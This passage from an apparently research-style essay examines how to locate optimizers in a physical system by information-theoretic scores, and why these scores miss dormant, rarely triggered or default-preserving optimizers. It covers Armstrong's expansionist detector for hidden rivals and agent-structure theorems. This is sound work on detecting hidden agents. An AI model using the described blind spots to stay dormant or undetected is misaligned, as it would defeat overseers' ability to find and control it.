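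Synergy also isn't enough to show that a group is pursuing a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents choose numbers that were supposed to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target. Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles that served the goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success in this experiment. The two together did, so the agents needed a common target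 as well as different contributions to it.

### Prices and false news

A market price combines what many traders know, and thousands of screens display copies of it. Reading one copy is nearly as useful as reading them all, but changing one has little effect. If someone pushes the price of tin down to 8 on one exchange while it trades at 10 on others, traders will buy it there and sell it elsewhere until the gap closes. To hold the price at 8, that person would have to keep selling tin for less than it is worth.

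False news can do more damage because it changes what traders believe everywhere at once. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to the president. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes. The Dow Jones index fell 143.5 points, or 0.98%. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the story, and according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, the Dow recovered almost as fast as it had fallen.

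A larger case followed on 7 April 2025, when a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an X account with more than 850,000 followers posted it and that Reuters published a similar headline citing the television channel CNBC. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* gives the timeline. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The White House denied the story, and by 10:41 the index had lost $2.5 trillion.

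A judge that cared about share prices would have found the headline extremely valuable to change at a horizon of ten minutes, but far less valuable at a horizon of an hour. The prices recovered because people outside the market could check the story and had a reason to deny it. If nobody had been able to check it, the prices would probably have stayed wrong for longer. The recovery didn't compensate anyone who sold at the bottom in 2013 or bought at the top in 2025, so a judge that cared about who owned what would have seen a lasting effect.

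Freezing one trader in the tin market would have little effect, since others would make the same trades, much as the caretaker takes over from a frozen thermostat. Freezing the price stops the market from adjusting. If the mines offer 10 tonnes less at every price, the price normally rises from 10 to 11 and supply matches demand again. If a regulator holds the price at 10, buyers still want 60 tonnes but sellers offer only 50, so the shortage remains. Hayek similarly says that prices work less well as they become more rigid. The freezing test therefore picks out the price, but copies of that variable are all over the market, so it has no single location.

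### Trees and corporations

A tree's DNA is like the identical copies in the table. For a forecaster who doesn't know the species, the DNA in one leaf cell is about as informative as all the DNA in the tree, so a search could return any cell. Altering that cell would hardly affect how the tree grows.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint finds no separate engine in a tree. He rejects DNA as the engine because it does nothing without the cell that reads it and the roots and leaves that supply the cell, even though it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to all of its copies can disable the tree. Natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but Flint rejects it too because it isn't a physical part of the patch of ground where the tree is growing.

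In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks whether a corporation is a subagent. A corporation falls somewhere between a robot and a tree. Armstrong also asks about a virulent meme that spreads through the human population and turns everyone into its subagents. Like DNA, the meme has so many copies that changing one person's mind would do little to stop it.

A corporation often has a more compact part that sets its goals. Flint describes a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. The team could probably manage without any one builder, but changing a few lines on the blueprint would produce a different house. A corporation can likewise replace most of its employees, while a short board resolution can give all of them a new goal. A search for valuable changes might therefore find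 the boardroom. That would be useful to a judge, though the boardroom can't build or sell anything without the rest of the corporation.

The tin market has no blueprint for a search to find. A new tax could change where the tin goes, but the search would then find the tax law, which is not what matches supply with demand. Armstrong's method for finding an AI that has spread itself over many subagents wouldn't help either. It involves looking for importance that was once concentrated, which requires that a single agent existed at some point, and a market may never have had one.

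### Charging for size

A search could find the whole tin market if it scored sets of parts instead of single parts. But the entire time slice would then come first, as in the four-state example, unless the search also had a penalty for size. The simplest is

score = I(A;F) − λ × (number of parts in A),

where A is the region and λ is the charge for each part.

With three voters, one vote scores 0.19 − λ, two score 0.5 − 2λ and all three score 1 − 3λ. The best region is all three voters if λ is below one third, and no voters if it is above. With 101 voters, λ has to be below about 0.01 bits for the search to select them all. The search would then also include the volcano and anything else that added more than 0.01 bits, so a λ low enough to keep a widely spread optimizer also lets in a lot of unrelated matter. With identical copies, the search selects just one, although a judge would have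 to alter two of the three to change the result.

Riedl makes another comparison, measuring how much more three agents together reveal about the group's future error than the best pair does. We can extend this to regions of any size by subtracting the score of the best region with one part fewer. Three voters then score 0.5, an exclusive-or pair scores 1, and the whole time slice scores 0 if it includes even one useless part, such as a doorknob. This rules out the whole slice without requiring a choice of λ. But large groups score poorly because each member adds so little. A group of 101 voters choosing between two goals for the turntable scores 0.079, just below the volcano's 0.081.

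Armstrong's limit on the judge's message suggests penalizing a region for the length of its description instead of its number of parts. "Everyone who trades tin" is a short description, though it covers people in many countries, whereas a list of a hundred unrelated air molecules would be long. But "everything" is shorter still, so the whole time slice would win again unless the search also penalized size. The searcher would also need a language that already had a word for trade. If the searcher started from a bare list of particles, the definition of a trader could be longer than a list of all the traders.

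## Optimizers that leave no mark on the prediction

A market scores low because thousands of parts share its influence. An optimizer in one place can also score low, or even zero, however competent it is. A few changes to the four-state example show four ways this can happen.

### Four ways to score zero

An optimizer might not act until after the prediction horizon. Suppose a clock keeps the controller disconnected for 100 years. At any shorter horizon the table stays where it started, so knowing the matter gives 1.98 bits and knowing the goal gives 0. At any longer horizon, the matter gives 0 and the goal gives 1.98 bits. No finite horizon is guaranteed to reveal the optimizer, because someone could have set the clock for a longer delay.

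A forecaster could average over all horizons, but the weights have to add up to 1, so distant horizons can't count for much. If each century counts half as much as the one before, all the centuries after the tenth have a combined weight of 1/1,024. A controller that starts acting only after the tenth century has an average score of 0.0019 bits, about a fortieth of the volcano's.

An optimizer may also act only under a rare condition. Suppose the controller works only when a nearby river floods, which happens with probability 0.001. For a forecaster who will know about any flood, knowing the goal provides 1.98 bits if there is one and nothing otherwise, or 0.002 bits on average. The goal would outrank the volcano only if the chance of a flood were above about 4%. A forecaster who can't tell whether there is a flood gains only about 0.000002 bits, because knowing the goal raises the chance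 of predicting the table's position from 25% to just 25.075%.

If the forecaster already knows about the optimizer and its goal, reading the goal again doesn't improve the forecast. One remedy is to ask how much worse the forecast would be if the forecaster forgot the goal. But forgetting the goal doesn't make the forecast worse if they still remember the printout in the drawer. They have to forget both to lose the full 1.98 bits. With a well-known optimizer such as a government, they would have to forget its laws, the newspapers and many conversations. The remedy also raises the score of everything familiar, including the Sun, because a forecaster who forgot about it would do very badly.

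Finally, an optimizer may keep things as they would have been anyway. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes agent-like behaviour as making a system depart from its "default" course, so an optimizer whose goal is the default course shows no such behaviour. Suppose there is no volcano and the controller's only aim is to keep the table where it started. A forecaster knows the starting position and thinks there is a 50% chance that the controller is connected. If nothing ever disturbs the table, finding out whether the controller is connected is worth 0 bits. If there is a 1% chance each year that something knocks the table into a random position, finding out is worth 0.004 bits for a forecast one year ahead and 0.44 bits for a forecast 200 years ahead.

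Pushing the table will reveal this guardian at once, but it won't reveal a controller that stays inactive until a certain date or a flood.

### A detector that fills the region

In September 2015 Armstrong proposed using a hypothetical expansionist, which fills all the space it can reach, to detect hidden rivals. Armstrong argued that a rival with no visible effect on the expansionist's plans almost certainly doesn't matter.

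The argument needs several assumptions. It must be possible to define the expansionist and an event that would switch it on. Its utility function v must not refer to the rival, though v may be lower if the rival uses up resources. An idealised estimator must be able to work out what both agents would do. Armstrong also assumes that the events that switch the two agents on are too far apart to influence each other.

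Armstrong then tests an AI that is supposed to have little influence by comparing its score with the expansionist's. Suppose v is 10 without the expansionist and 1,000 with it, and that the AI lowers the 1,000 to 998. The expansionist scores about 988 and the AI scores 2, so the AI passes. If the AI instead destroyed the expansionist at once, v would stay at 10. The expansionist would then score 0 and the AI 990, so the AI would fail. Armstrong also suggests a stricter comparison with a weak expansionist that humans could easily stop.

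However, a dormant optimizer can matter even if it has no visible effect. Suppose the comparison ends in the year 3000 and the optimizer starts work in 4000. If the expansionist has left it undisturbed, v is the same with or without the optimizer, so its score is 0.

Armstrong later helped work out an example of such an optimizer. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations are waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so a joule allows more computation in a colder universe. The background temperature will stop falling in about 1.4 trillion years. The paper estimates that a civilization that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation.

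The expansionist would probably detect most civilizations of this kind by encountering their machines. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a waiting civilization would leave machines behind to guard its resources, and that these might stop anyone from launching self-replicating probes.

A dormant optimizer that needs few resources is harder to find. According to the same paper, the mass-energy of the Earth, saved for the cold era, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. The paper's estimate for the planets and other condensed matter in a supercluster is about 7 × 10¹⁷ times the Earth's mass. An expansionist that overlooked one such planet would lose very little, so the detector works only if the expansionist searches everywhere.

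Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. A civilization can put the entropy from its computing into any matter that hasn't yet reached equilibrium, instead of releasing it into the cosmic background. This uses up one bit of order for each bit erased, whatever the background temperature. They conclude that waiting has no advantage until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has fully exploited it. If they are right, a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would expand first, and would be easy to see.

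This removes one motive for dormancy, but an optimizer could be dormant for other reasons, such as a timer someone has set. To cover those cases, v would have to count outcomes at all future times, which again means choosing how much weight to give each century.

### Removing the agent

An optimizer could make many other places look important by letting its behaviour depend on them. Armstrong replied in *Detecting agents and subagents* that these places lose their importance in a counterfactual world without the agent.

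A searcher who doesn't yet know what to remove could still apply this test by removing each region in turn. Suppose a controller lights a lamp whenever an odd number of three switches are up. Flipping any switch changes the lamp, so each switch has a change score of 1. If the searcher removes the controller, the lamp stays dark and all three scores fall to 0. If the searcher removes one switch by fixing it in the down position, the other two still score 1. The controller therefore stands out, even if the searcher didn't know beforehand that it was the agent.

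However, cutting the lamp's power cable has the same effect as removing the controller. Every light switch in a town matters only while the power station is running. Removing regions one at a time therefore finds whatever the other regions depend on, which may not be an agent.

The searcher also has to decide what to replace the removed region with. If the replacement is a controller that lights the lamp for an even number of switches, every switch keeps its score of 1. An optimizer spread over many parts may survive the loss of any one of them, so the searcher would have to try removing sets of regions, and there are usually far too many sets to test. Someone must also draw up the list of regions, just as someone must choose the variables for the procedure in *Discovering Agents*.

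Armstrong's reply is therefore only partly circular. It works best when someone already has a particular AI in mind, because removing the AI then means not switching it on.

### Averages and worst cases

The controller that waits for a flood scores low because the average includes all the dry years. Using the highest score across conditions instead of the average avoids this, since knowing the goal is worth 2 bits when there is a flood and no eruption.

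Unfortunately, the same change raises the scores of rare catastrophes, because for any disaster one can invent a condition under which its chance is about one half. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid is about to hit. Finding out whether it will is worth about 0.00002 bits on average. But given that either an asteroid is coming or twenty coins have just landed heads, the chance of an impact is about one half, since twenty heads are about as unlikely as the asteroid. Finding out is then worth almost 1 bit.

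| Region | Chance that it affects the future | Average score | Highest score under any condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of the flood controller | 0.001 | 0.002 bits | 2 bits |
| Volcano | 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |
| Asteroid | 0.000001 | 0.00002 bits | 1 bit |

The goal ranks first in this table only because it has four possible values. If it had two, it would tie with the volcano and the asteroid, and a detailed description of the ash or the crater would put them ahead of the goal.

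The searcher could exclude contrived conditions by allowing only those with a probability of at least one in a thousand. Suppose the flood and the asteroid each have a probability of one in a million. The most favourable condition allowed then raises the chance of either to one in a thousand. Under such a condition, the asteroid scores 0.011 bits, while the goal scores 0.002 bits for a forecaster who will know about any flood. The asteroid scores higher because a forecaster who learns about it also learns whether the rare event will happen.

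Maximising the result of the freezing test works better than maximising the number of bits. The controller's action scores highly on that test during a flood, while the volcano and the asteroid don't compensate for anything under any condition. This search therefore finds the rarely active controller and excludes the catastrophes, although it still admits passive systems, such as a ball in a valley. The search is difficult because there are so many conditions to try. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, and the searcher doesn't know that the fact about the river is the one that matters.

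### Looking inside

The dormant controller's goal is in its memory even while no forecast depends on it. One could therefore look for optimizers by their internal structure instead of their effects. *Defining agents* suggests that detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents its values and its model of the world. Many accounts add a search process that uses the model to choose actions.

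Whether an optimizer must contain these things is known as the agent structure problem. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* informally conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) takes that behaviour to be steering distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Wentworth says in the comments that he also meant the steering to be robust. Robustness matters because a virus can make people all over the world cough without having a model of anything. One commenter's example of a robust system is a thermostat that could keep a room warm even if a hostile human civilization were trying to cool it.

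If someone proved the conjecture, observers could infer a minimum amount of agent structure from a system's performance, but they would need a maximum to rule out a hidden optimizer. A controller waiting for its date hasn't performed at all, so observers couldn't use the theorem to learn anything about it. According to a reply in the comments on *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, the approach wouldn't detect an agent that had no effect on performance during the period measured, though it would "in the limit" of unlimited time.

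Most of the proofs so far concern the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps. They show how to work out the probabilities that govern the agent's world from its choices alone. The agent has to bet on whether an action will produce a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts, or more often. If the result follows 30% of the time and there are 100 attempts, a competent agent will change its bet when k is near 30. For a result with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

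√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent.

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for a result that happens half the time. For a result that happens once in a thousand times, it is at most 0.0067, which is more than six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can therefore be competent without having learned about rare events. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate results of its actions doesn't need a world model.

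In a test on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for agents that do well only on average, and extends the approach to agents that see only part of their world. But as Nayebi notes, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states if its goals never test the difference. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) likewise gives guarantees only for the parts of a model that an agent's certified performance depends on. In other parts, poor performance could be due to either bad planning or a bad model.

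These methods don't locate optimizers, because they start with an agent that someone has already identified and can set goals for. They show that the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but they don't show where that information is stored or whether the agent uses it to plan. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form of an internal model.

An agent might not contain a separate model of the world. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes an agent that starts with a rough plan and adjusts it repeatedly. Each time, it generates a batch of possible worlds, scores how well each one fits the evidence, and changes the plan slightly, giving more weight to the worlds that fit better. Flint argues that it eventually reaches the same plan as an agent that builds a model first and then plans. But someone who read its memory would never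 find a model representing its overall beliefs.

Flint's agent generally needs more computation than one with a separate model, so efficient agents may tend to have a structure that a searcher could recognise. In another of his examples, a central computer builds simple robots, keeps the designs that gather the most resources and makes more like them the next day. It is hard to say where this system's world model is. A faster version trains a program to predict how each design will perform and then searches for a good design, so the model and the search are both easy to identify. Flint suspects that this is only one of many possible ways to build an optimizer, and nobody has proved that the most efficient optimizers must be built this way.

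Size also limits how strange an optimizer's internal structure can be. With two possible observations at each step, a look-up table that replaced a planner for 50 steps would need more than 10¹⁵ rows. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* excludes such tables by limiting the length of a system's description. When a searcher suspects that a particular region contains an optimizer, the region's physical size sets a similar limit.

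A search for structure would also find planners that have almost no influence. Flint points out that a very general planning program running on an ordinary computer would be too slow to do anything interesting, even with sensors and motors attached. The search would list this program alongside a dangerous one, so someone would still have to estimate what each could do.

Recognising a goal also takes more than reading memory. The controller's memory and the printout in the drawer contain the same number, but only the one in memory is a goal, because the controller would turn the table to match it. Moving the clock forward or simulating a flood can confirm this. Researchers test neural networks similarly, by altering a network's representation of the world and checking whether its behaviour changes to fit. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to prove that a network has a world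 model risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the network will adapt correctly to the change, and only a system that already had a causal model could be relied on to do so.

Testing a controller in isolation is much easier than predicting the whole world's future, and the test can run a simulated clock past any horizon the forecaster has chosen. But the searcher first has to pick out the controller from everything else in the time slice, and the region's score gives no reason to start there.
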